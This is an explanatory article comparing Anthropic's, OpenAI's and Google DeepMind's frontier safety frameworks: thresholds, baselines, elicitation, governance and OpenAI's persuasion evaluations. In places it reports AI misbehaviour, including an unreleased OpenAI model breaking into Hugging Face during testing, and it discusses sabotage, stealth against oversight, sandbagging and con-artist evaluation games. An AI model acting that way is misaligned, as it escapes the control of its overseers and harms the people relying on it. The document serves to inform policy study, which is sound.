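# Comparing the risk thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

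## What are Anthropic's safety levels, OpenAI's High and Critical, and DeepMind's critical capability levels?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop some of the world's most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. Each company has a public policy, generally called a frontier safety framework, for models that could help cause a catastrophe. The framework lists the dangerous abilities the company watches for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, or help a person do, that calls for stronger protection. Anthropic uses the term AI Safety Levels (ASLs), OpenAI uses High and Critical capability, and Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels (CCLs).

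Anthropic was the first of the three to publish a policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), whose version history (Anthropic, 2026) begins on 19 September 2023. OpenAI released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) on 17 May 2024. This made it the third frontier company to adopt such a policy, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), by a member of the research organisation GovAI.

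The frameworks concern extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Lesser harms fall under other company policies. Each company writes its own thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them, and revises the text when it sees fit. Together, the three companies have issued at least fourteen versions of their frameworks since September 2023, and several changed what the labels mean, so a label's meaning can depend on the document's date.

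### From a test to a safeguard

Under all three frameworks, the company tests a model, compares the results with a threshold, and adds safeguards if the model has reached the threshold or may soon do so. Safeguards are measures that make harm less likely, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, screening conversations with software, limiting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy).

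Many of the thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with a stated baseline of other tools. For example, a chemistry student who fails at a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, but succeeds with a model's help, has received uplift. There is no uplift if the textbooks alone would have been enough, even if the model's answers sound expert. Testing a model's knowledge therefore provides only indirect evidence of uplift.

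OpenAI's testers begin with automated tests, each with a preset score at which the model may have reached a threshold. They try to bring out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation, because a determined attacker would do the same. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people may find better ways to use the model after its release.

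The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an examination by outside specialists. It weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, rather than relying on a single score. If the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways harm could still occur, the protection against each and how well that protection works. It also includes an estimate of the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The panel then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

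Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divides similar work into five steps: identifying risks, assessing them as they would be without safeguards, applying safeguards, assessing the risk that remains, and deciding whether to accept it. A model that has reached a critical capability level (CCL) also needs a safety case, which is a checkable written argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

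Anthropic gives fixed tests less weight. Since October 2024 it has required an affirmative case that a model is far enough from a threshold, reasoning that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or give warnings too early. It publishes a system card alongside a new model, describing the tests it ran and their results. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it also issues a Risk Report every three to six months. This report covers all its public models and some internal ones, and must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risks.

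### How the meaning of ASL changed

In the first version of the RSP, an AI Safety Level could describe either a model or the protections around it, as in "an ASL-3 model" or "ASL-3 safeguards".

Version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024, ended the double meaning by using ASL only for "groups of technical and operational safeguards". It also introduced the terms Capability Thresholds, for what a model can do, and Required Safeguards, for the protections that must follow. Anthropic made the change to aim protections at particular abilities instead of sorting whole models into broad classes. The phrase "ASL-3 model" has been loose shorthand since then, and strictly it can only mean a model that Anthropic runs behind ASL-3 safeguards.

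The safeguards required at a given level can also change. In version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but a new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor, but claims of ASL-3 security made before and after it are not quite equivalent.

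A larger change came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, which Anthropic described as a comprehensive rewrite. Its Appendix B keeps the term ASL for the safeguards that Anthropic maintains on existing models. For more capable future models, Anthropic no longer wants to specify a list of controls in advance, an approach it had found "overly rigid". Instead, it describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk and which attackers that argument has to cover. The table of thresholds in version 3.0 mentions ASL-3 protections but no higher ASL, so the question of when Anthropic will "reach ASL-4", which made sense under the older versions, no longer has a defined answer.

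The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an example of such an argument. Its case about misalignment, the danger that models act on goals their developers did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Readers can dispute each claim separately, but they can no longer check controls against a list, as they could under the older ASL standards.

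Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem, in which the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to build safeguards while others pressed ahead with weak ones. Version 3.0 therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and ties both to the same thresholds. The older scheme had also become hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite took effect, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than it liked.

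Three smaller updates followed in April and May 2026. They clarified the threshold for AI research, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that oversees the company) more say over outside reviews, and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. At the start of July 2026, the latest version on Anthropic's list was 3.3, effective 26 May.

A company can declare that it has met a threshold even when it judges that its newest released model has not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a later company filing, dated 10 November, in which Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold, based on the models it expects to build. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the filing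 concerns the company's rate of progress, while the system card concerns a single model.

### Why OpenAI dropped Low and Medium

OpenAI's scale originally had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, kept only High and Critical. OpenAI explained that Low and Medium "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". The Medium rating in 2024 system cards therefore has no equivalent in the current framework, which gives no label to models below High.

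OpenAI's two remaining thresholds are High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new, unprecedented kind of route to such harm. A model with a High capability needs adequate safeguards before release and appropriate security during development. A model with a Critical capability also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI rates each category separately, so a model can be High in cybersecurity and have no rating in another field.

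Version 2 also changed which fields carry ratings at all. For a full place in the framework, as a Tracked Category, a capability has to create a risk that passes five tests:

- there is a plausible path from the capability to the harm;
- OpenAI can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe;
- the danger is new, in that people could not bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021;
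- the harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It studies five other subjects, which it calls Research Categories, without setting these thresholds. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in tests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the framework would no longer cover persuasion. If a model has no High rating in a subject, it may have fallen short of the threshold, or OpenAI may not have set one.

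This version may soon be replaced. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, saying that much of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the decision to an unreleased OpenAI model's break-in to the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and to the company's conclusion that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached Critical capability in cybersecurity.

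No finished rewrite had appeared by late November 2026, and OpenAI was still using the old labels. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, of 1 September, designated Astra the company's first Critical model and linked to the April 2025 framework. On 5 November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. This is awkward for OpenAI, because it had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Its practice has changed in the meantime. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes new safety cases and a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to release. But the public definitions of High and Critical are still those of April 2025.

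### What DeepMind added below its critical levels

A critical capability level (CCL) is a capability level at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. To set one, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then determines the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow them. A model that reaches a CCL is not necessarily dangerous to release, because the CCL describes the model before safeguards, which may reduce the risk.

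In the current version of DeepMind's framework, the critical capability levels have names such as "Cyber uplift level 1" and "CBRN uplift level 1", where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Every level 1 already refers to severe harm or to research abilities that could make AI much harder to control. The document has no level 2, so the numbering can mislead newcomers who expect level 1 to be the lowest of several levels.

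Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds a little below the CCLs, because a model might reach a CCL between two rounds of tests. These early warnings are based on test results, expert assessments and other evidence. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the CCL and prepares a response plan. If the model is far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include resetting the alert threshold.

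Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, added tracked capability levels (TCLs) for capabilities that could lead to "significant" harm, a grade below "severe". TCLs have their own assessment and safeguards, in proportion to that lesser harm. A model at a TCL needs a residual risk assessment but no safety case. Of the two TCLs so far, one covers CBRN weapons and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get round basic oversight and to work out and exploit the details of its own deployment.

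Google DeepMind's TCLs have little in common with the lower grades that OpenAI removed a year earlier, because a TCL sets off a process and OpenAI's Medium, by the company's own account, had no operational role. GovAI's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the TCLs as good practice but points out that the CBRN versions of the TCL and the CCL differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", and that Google DeepMind does not explain where one ends and the other begins. It also finds the definition for stealth vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had met it.

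### The versions in force

At the end of July 2026, version 3.1 was the newest framework version on Google DeepMind's published list. The table compares it with the latest known versions of the other two frameworks. For Anthropic's thresholds, the table uses the names from version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework; later updates refined some of the definitions.

| Company | Framework and version | Risk domains | Names of the thresholds |
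|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 (26 May 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | No common label. Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production; Novel chemical/biological weapons production; High-stakes sabotage opportunities; Automated R&D in key domains |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025; rewrite pending) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical in each domain |
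| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment | CCLs in every domain; TCLs for CBRN and for stealth and situational awareness |

The term ASL does not appear in the last column because Anthropic's current thresholds have descriptive names and ASL refers to safeguards. The domains also differ between companies. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and only Google DeepMind has one for manipulation.

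OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second document, written to meet legal duties, whose terms may differ from those in their main frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers obligations under laws such as the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI notes there that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also handles statutory definitions, such as those in California's SB 53, outside the RSP. Google DeepMind appears to have kept everything in one document, which the GovAI author tentatively welcomes.

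## Why can the three sets of thresholds not be placed on one scale?

A conversion table between the frameworks would have to pair each company's thresholds with those of the others. Similar wording is a poor guide to which ones belong together, because every threshold combines several separate choices. Seven of them matter for a comparison:

- the domain, or field of danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks;
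- the actor, meaning whoever gains the ability, which may be a novice, a trained team or the AI system itself;
- the outcome, or what that actor can now do;
- the baseline, or the tools the actor would otherwise have had;
- the size of the harm that could follow;
- the evidence that the company accepts as showing a model has crossed;
- the consequence, or what the company then has to do.

Two thresholds are equivalent only if all seven parts match. Suppose two thresholds differ only in the actor, with one covering novices and the other trained biologists. A model that explains basic laboratory work well could greatly increase what novices can achieve without teaching the biologists anything, so it would cross only the novice threshold. Similar examples exist for the other parts. If only the consequence differs, two companies will agree that a model has crossed the threshold, but one might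 halt development while the other continues.

Some unequal thresholds can still be ranked. If two thresholds are identical except that one requires more deaths, that one is higher, and any model that crosses it also crosses the lower one. But two thresholds can't be ranked if each is more demanding than the other in one part. For example, helping a novice kill thousands and helping an expert kill millions are different abilities, and a model might have either one without the other, so neither threshold is higher. Mathematicians call a set like this partially ordered, and it doesn't fit on a single scale because a scale must rank every pair.

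The same models might still cross mismatched thresholds in practice, but that would depend on the models, and only testing them could show it.

### Who gains what ability, and compared with what

The three companies' risk domains overlap but are not identical. Google DeepMind's CBRN domain includes nuclear and radiological weapons, while OpenAI sets no thresholds for these. The newest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not for nuclear or radiological ones. A model that helped someone build a radiological "dirty bomb" could therefore reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) at Google DeepMind, but the other two companies have no threshold for that capability.

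The companies also describe the actor differently. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's High threshold concerns a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns "low to medium resourced actors", which refers to money and equipment rather than skill. An actor can have skill or resources without having both, as an unemployed virologist or a rich cult might. For AI research, each company uses its own staff as the reference point. OpenAI considers the effect on every OpenAI researcher, Google DeepMind considers research teams at Google, and Anthropic considers all its research scientists and engineers. These workforces differ in size and skill, so a model could become able to replace one before another.

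The thresholds also differ in the outcome they specify. OpenAI's High threshold for weapons requires that a model enable a novice to create a known threat. Anthropic's nearest threshold requires significant help both with creating or obtaining a weapon and with deploying it. A model that enabled a novice to make a toxin but could not help spread it would meet OpenAI's description but arguably not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's framework refers to uplift "in reference scenarios" but does not describe those scenarios.

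Some thresholds describe how a model is used rather than what it can do. Google DeepMind's CCL for accelerating machine learning research applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", substantially speeding up progress. Anthropic heads its list "capability or usage threshold", and one entry depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what sensitive assets it can reach. Version 3.0 called this entry "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", and version 3.4 calls it "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". An unchanged model could cross that threshold if its developer used it for more important work.

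The companies compare their models with different baselines, which can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. For its High threshold in biology and chemistry, OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, but it states no baseline for non-novel weapons. Google DeepMind uses a baseline "without generative AI" for all its misuse thresholds. This differs from OpenAI's baseline because search engines, databases and laboratory equipment have improved since 2021.

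In a hypothetical example, 10% of novices complete a laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 18% with the best AI models of 2023, and 30% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over the 2021 baseline and 12 over the 2023 baseline. If two companies both treated an uplift of 15 points as significant, only the one using the 2021 baseline would find that the model had crossed the threshold.

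### How much harm counts

Of the three companies, only OpenAI puts numbers on the harm. Its minimum is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a cyberattack that injured nobody could qualify on financial damage alone. The same minimum applies to High and Critical, because the two levels generally differ in whether the route to harm is new. In biology, however, the danger also rises with the level, as OpenAI associates Critical with weapons that could kill millions.

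Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a number. It gives two examples, existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". For novel weapons it is more specific, requiring the potential for consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Anthropic had set this minimum higher in version 3.0, at damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19. A weapon that could cause another pandemic of about the same severity would not have met the threshold in February 2026 but meets the current wording, although the threshold's name has not changed.

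Google DeepMind uses the words "significant" and "severe" without attaching a figure to either. Its misuse CCLs also refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", without specifying whether "severe scale" describes the event or the expected harm. In risk analysis, expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. For example, if a model raises the yearly probability of an attack that would kill 100,000 people from one in a thousand to three in a thousand, the additional expected harm is 0.002 × 100,000, or 200 deaths a year. This model easily qualifies if "severe scale" describes the attack, but 200 deaths a year may be too few if it describes the expected harm.

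An attack that killed 5,000 people would exceed OpenAI's minimum level of harm. It would probably not meet Anthropic's general definition, because it would be hard to call it an existential threat or a destabilisation of global systems, although Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons uses the looser phrase "catastrophic damages". Nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell whether the company would count the attack as severe. An event that did destabilise global systems would almost certainly exceed OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's general minimum therefore looks lower than Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's cannot be ranked against either.

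Even OpenAI's numbers give only the size of an event, not how much more probable a model must make it to reach the threshold. All three companies describe that increase in probability with words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "acceptable".

### Why ASL-3 is a different kind of label

The comparison so far has been between thresholds. But an ASL is a set of safeguards, so asking whether High is the same as ASL-3 confuses a threshold with safeguards.

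In explaining its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic described the principle behind its original policy as a series of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded certain capability levels, then the company should introduce stricter safeguards. OpenAI's High and Critical labels and Google DeepMind's CCLs mostly describe what a model can do, which is the "if", while Anthropic's ASL-3 label describes the safeguards, which are the "then". High and ASL-3 are therefore not equivalent. A capability level and a set of safeguards often occur together, but a company can also apply safeguards as a precaution, and one set of safeguards can cover several capabilities.

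ASL-3 cannot serve as even a rough capability label, because it goes with two thresholds. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that help people with basic training make known kinds of weapon. For models that can stand in for rare experts in designing new kinds, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes ASL-3 as the minimum that Anthropic promises at both weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The fact that a model has ASL-3 safeguards does not show which of the two thresholds it has crossed, if either.

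Anthropic had already concluded in March 2025 that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and it therefore dropped a commitment to define the tests for each ASL by the time it was developing models at the level below. Google DeepMind's numbering shows the same problem. Its cyber CCL and its CCLs for accelerating and fully automating AI research are all "level 1", yet the company recommends a different strength of protection against theft for each.

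### When the tests are inconclusive

Test results are often inconclusive, and the companies have different rules for how to act on them. Suppose specialists estimate a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that acts whenever it cannot rule out a crossing would add safeguards. A company that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not would wait. The first company would have more false alarms but miss fewer dangerous models. None of the three frameworks gives such a percentage, so readers have to infer each company's rule from the framework's wording and the company's actions.

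Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group responds to doubt by asking for more evidence. OpenAI also starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that, after several days of internal tests and expert assessment, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. After further tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did have them. For the 25 days in between, Astra had a status that Version 2 of the framework does not define.

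Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model could stay behind the weaker ASL-2 safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and otherwise needed ASL-3. Version 3.4 has no general rule for uncertain cases. Anthropic's Risk Reports discuss whether the company believes it has crossed each threshold, and the thresholds require different degrees of certainty. The threshold for misaligned systems applies as soon as it is "plausible" that a system could carry out catastrophic sabotage, while the one for automated research applies only if Anthropic determines that its models could replace its researchers or that progress has dramatically accelerated.

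Google DeepMind handles most doubt through its alert thresholds, so a model with worrying results can set off an alert without receiving the CCL label. For stealth and situational awareness, however, a model reaches the tracked capability level when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. The same degree of doubt may therefore lead to a label for stealth but only an alert for cyberattacks.

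The size of the safety margin is also uncertain, so "close to the threshold" has no common meaning across the three companies. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model could be scaled up considerably between tests without reaching a threshold unnoticed. In October 2024 the company replaced the number with general requirements, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to set a precise buffer. Google DeepMind still uses a buffer, and may widen it if progress speeds up, but does not publish its size.

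### How hard the testers try

Two companies could agree on a threshold and a passing score and still reach different results with the same model, because a score depends on elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's abilities. In one common technique, best-of-N, testers let a model attempt a task several times and keep the best answer. If a model succeeds in 20% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The same model would therefore look weak to a tester who allows one attempt and strong to a tester who allows ten and can recognise a good answer.

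In a review of its first year under the RSP, Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques of this kind, including best-of-N and prompting the model to reason step by step. It believed the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

The frameworks set different standards for this work. OpenAI aims for the "high end" of what attackers could be expected to draw out of a model, and adjusts the effort to the access they would have. If it planned to release a model's weights, for example, its testers should also retrain the model as an attacker might. Google DeepMind aims to assess the systems that people will "likely" build with a model, using suitable software and computing power. OpenAI also commits to testing a version that almost never refuses, while Google DeepMind's framework makes no such commitment. This difference can affect the results, because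 a model that refuses three questions in ten cannot score above 70%, however much it knows.

In fields other than AI research, Google DeepMind expects attackers to try harder than its own testers. It does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than Google does, so it may judge the CCLs for AI research partly by how much its models have sped up its own work. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy required testers to match the efforts of likely adversaries, but version 3.4 sets no standard for elicitation. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

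### Who makes the decision

Because so much depends on judgement, it matters who decides. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

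At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards, but both bodies must approve in advance if the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

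Under all three frameworks, the company itself decides whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic requires an outside review in some circumstances, and the reviewers publish their disagreements, but they cannot overrule the company. Conscientious executives at two of the companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same borderline evidence without breaking their own companies' rules.

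### One ambiguous model, several labels

In an invented case that brings these differences together, a developer tests whether a new model can help novices make a known biological weapon. The model exceeds the preset warning score on two of four automated tests. The developer then runs a laboratory trial of a harmless but comparable procedure with 40 novices. Nine of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with five of the 20 who do not.

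The difference is 20 percentage points, but the trial is small. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +49 points, so the results are compatible with no uplift or a very large one. In this comparison, all three companies receive this same evidence, although in reality they would have run different tests.

| Rule | What happens | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 as written | The Safety Advisory Group finds that the model has crossed, or asks for more research | High, or none yet |
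| OpenAI, following its approach to Astra | The company announces that it cannot rule out the capability | An interim status outside the written framework |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (superseded) | The company cannot show that the model is far enough from the threshold | ASL-3 safeguards, without a finding that the model has crossed |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a written judgement | No level; the judgement could go either way |
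| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | The company investigates how close the model is and prepares a response plan | Alert threshold reached, but not necessarily the CCL |

OpenAI's outcome requires some interpretation. Under its framework, the group can conclude that a model lacks the capability if its automated tests stay below their warning scores. Two of the tests here exceeded those scores, so a finding of High or a request for more research fits the text better than immediately concluding that the model lacks the capability. At Google DeepMind, the model might also reach the lower tracked capability level for CBRN weapons, if the company judged that it created a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm.

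Here, "High", "ASL-3" and "alert threshold" all describe one model with one set of results. Someone who saw only these labels in three announcements might think they described three models of unequal danger.

### The argument that the frameworks are basically alike

These differences arguably deserve less weight, because all three companies follow the same basic steps from test to safeguard. Google DeepMind regards four core components as common to frameworks of this kind: identifying dangerous capability levels, detecting when a model reaches them, preparing safeguards, and involving outsiders where appropriate. It cites the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI among its references.

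The frameworks are similar partly by design. OpenAI notes that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that a framework from Meta influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track. The companies also worry about many of the same events. For example, each has a threshold for models that could help people without great expertise or resources carry out a chemical or biological attack. One could therefore argue that High, ASL-3 and CCL are different names for roughly the same stage of danger, and that almost no two safety rules could be compared if they had to match perfectly on seven points.

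The argument is right about the procedure, and broadly right about the first and last of the seven parts, since the main domains overlap and crossing a threshold generally calls for stronger safeguards. It does not hold for the parts in between, where the differences are more than verbal and could change how a model is classified. Using the same terms would not change a 2021 baseline to a 2023 one, give Google DeepMind a figure for severe harm, or settle what to do with the ambiguous model. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, writing that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

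Where the wording is vague, outsiders also cannot tell from the documents whether two thresholds that look alike would be applied alike. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, found the second version clearly better structured than the original but underspecified. It objected that the sections on safeguards say little about how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment.

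Under their rules for responding to competitors, all three companies have to assess a competitor's model against their own thresholds, whatever label the competitor has given it. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has released a model that meets OpenAI's definition of High or Critical without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind may take into account whether another company's public model has reached the same CCL. Anthropic has made promises that depend on whether competitors have "highly capable" models, a term it defines by its own threshold for automated AI research.

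## Why is a "high" persuasion score not the same as ASL-3?

From December 2023 to April 2025, OpenAI's framework rated how well a model could change people's minds. A High persuasion score was not equivalent to ASL-3, because Anthropic has no threshold for persuasion and its ASL-3 safeguards go with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The two levels are easy to confuse because both seem to mark the point at which a model needs special protection.

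### The four levels of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. Strong persuasion normally takes rare skill and a lot of work, as in a one-to-one grassroots conversation or a highly polished podcast. OpenAI was largely concerned that a model with the same skill could produce such material for almost nothing, so it graded models mainly by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

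| Level | What the model can do | Why it matters, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Match a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
| Medium | Match typical human content, such as an op-ed in a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Helps biased journalists, election campaigners and scammers, much like a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
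| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI did not explain who counts as a country-wide change agent. The phrase suggests someone like the leader of a national movement, who would be far more persuasive than the typical op-ed writer. A professional speechwriter or champion debater would fall somewhere between the two, and the definitions do not make clear which level a model of that skill should get. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them. It also counted deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) as part of persuasion.

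### A score before safeguards and a score after

OpenAI's scorecard had two scores for each category. For the pre-mitigation score, testers would examine the model without safeguards, using tailored prompts and versions that OpenAI had retrained for the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation score, they would run the same tests with the safeguards in place.

The framework included a sample scorecard with invented results, in which a model scored Medium for persuasion before safeguards and Low afterwards. The imaginary model's political articles changed more minds than human-written ones until safeguards reduced their effect to that of a low-quality article. The model did no better than human writers at raising money for charity. It also failed to trick employees into entering their passwords on a fake site or to talk them into copying its weights. The scorecard had X and Y in place of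 percentages, so it didn't show how large an effect would count.

If a model had scored High before safeguards, OpenAI would have had to protect it better against theft and hold it back until safeguards lowered the score to Medium or below. In OpenAI's example of this case, foreign disinformation groups are the likely thieves, and an outside audit confirms the Medium score before release. Restricting the model to trusted users could have counted as a safeguard.

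If the score had stayed High despite the safeguards, OpenAI could not have released the model but could have continued to develop it. OpenAI would have had to stop development only if the score had still been Critical after safeguards.

"High in persuasion" could therefore mean a strong ability or a large remaining risk, depending on whether the score was from before or after safeguards. Suppose a model scored High before safeguards and Medium after them. OpenAI could have released it, and it would have resembled a model that Anthropic runs under ASL-3 safeguards, because both have a dangerous ability with protections around it. A table that matched ASL-3 with a High score after safeguards would have left this model out.

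### How OpenAI tested persuasion

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a text experiment in which participants read articles by GPT-4o or talked to it as a chatbot about selected political topics. OpenAI compared the effect on their opinions with that of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. This put its text marginally into the Medium category under thresholds that OpenAI had registered in advance.

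In the voice experiment, more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race heard a recorded clip or held a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker. OpenAI measured the shift in their hypothetical party preferences. GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations 65% of the effect of human conversations. A week later, the measured effects were 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. OpenAI rated the voice mode Low.

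A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category. GPT-4o's result for text persuasion was marginally Medium and its other categories were Low, so it was rated Medium overall. Someone who saw only the overall rating could easily have thought it reflected a danger from weapons or hacking.

For later models, OpenAI used a test based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* explains that a model wrote replies to existing posts, and human evaluators graded these and real human replies from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored roughly 80% to 90%. These scores don't measure how often the replies changed someone's mind, because the original posters never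 answered them.

OpenAI also asked people to choose between political messages by two different models. The messages from o1 beat those from GPT-4o in 53.3% of comparisons, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. The latest GPT-4o also beat o3-mini.

The remaining tests were games in which the target was another AI model. In MakeMePay, the tested model played a con artist and tried to get money from GPT-4o, which had been given an imaginary $100. In MakeMeSay, the tested model tried to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword before GPT-4o guessed what it was. OpenAI (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations and won the codeword game 72% of the time.

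| Model | Persuasion rating | Conversations with a payment | Codeword games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Medium | 79% (before safeguards) | 62% |
| Deep research | Medium | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | Medium | 57% | 72% |

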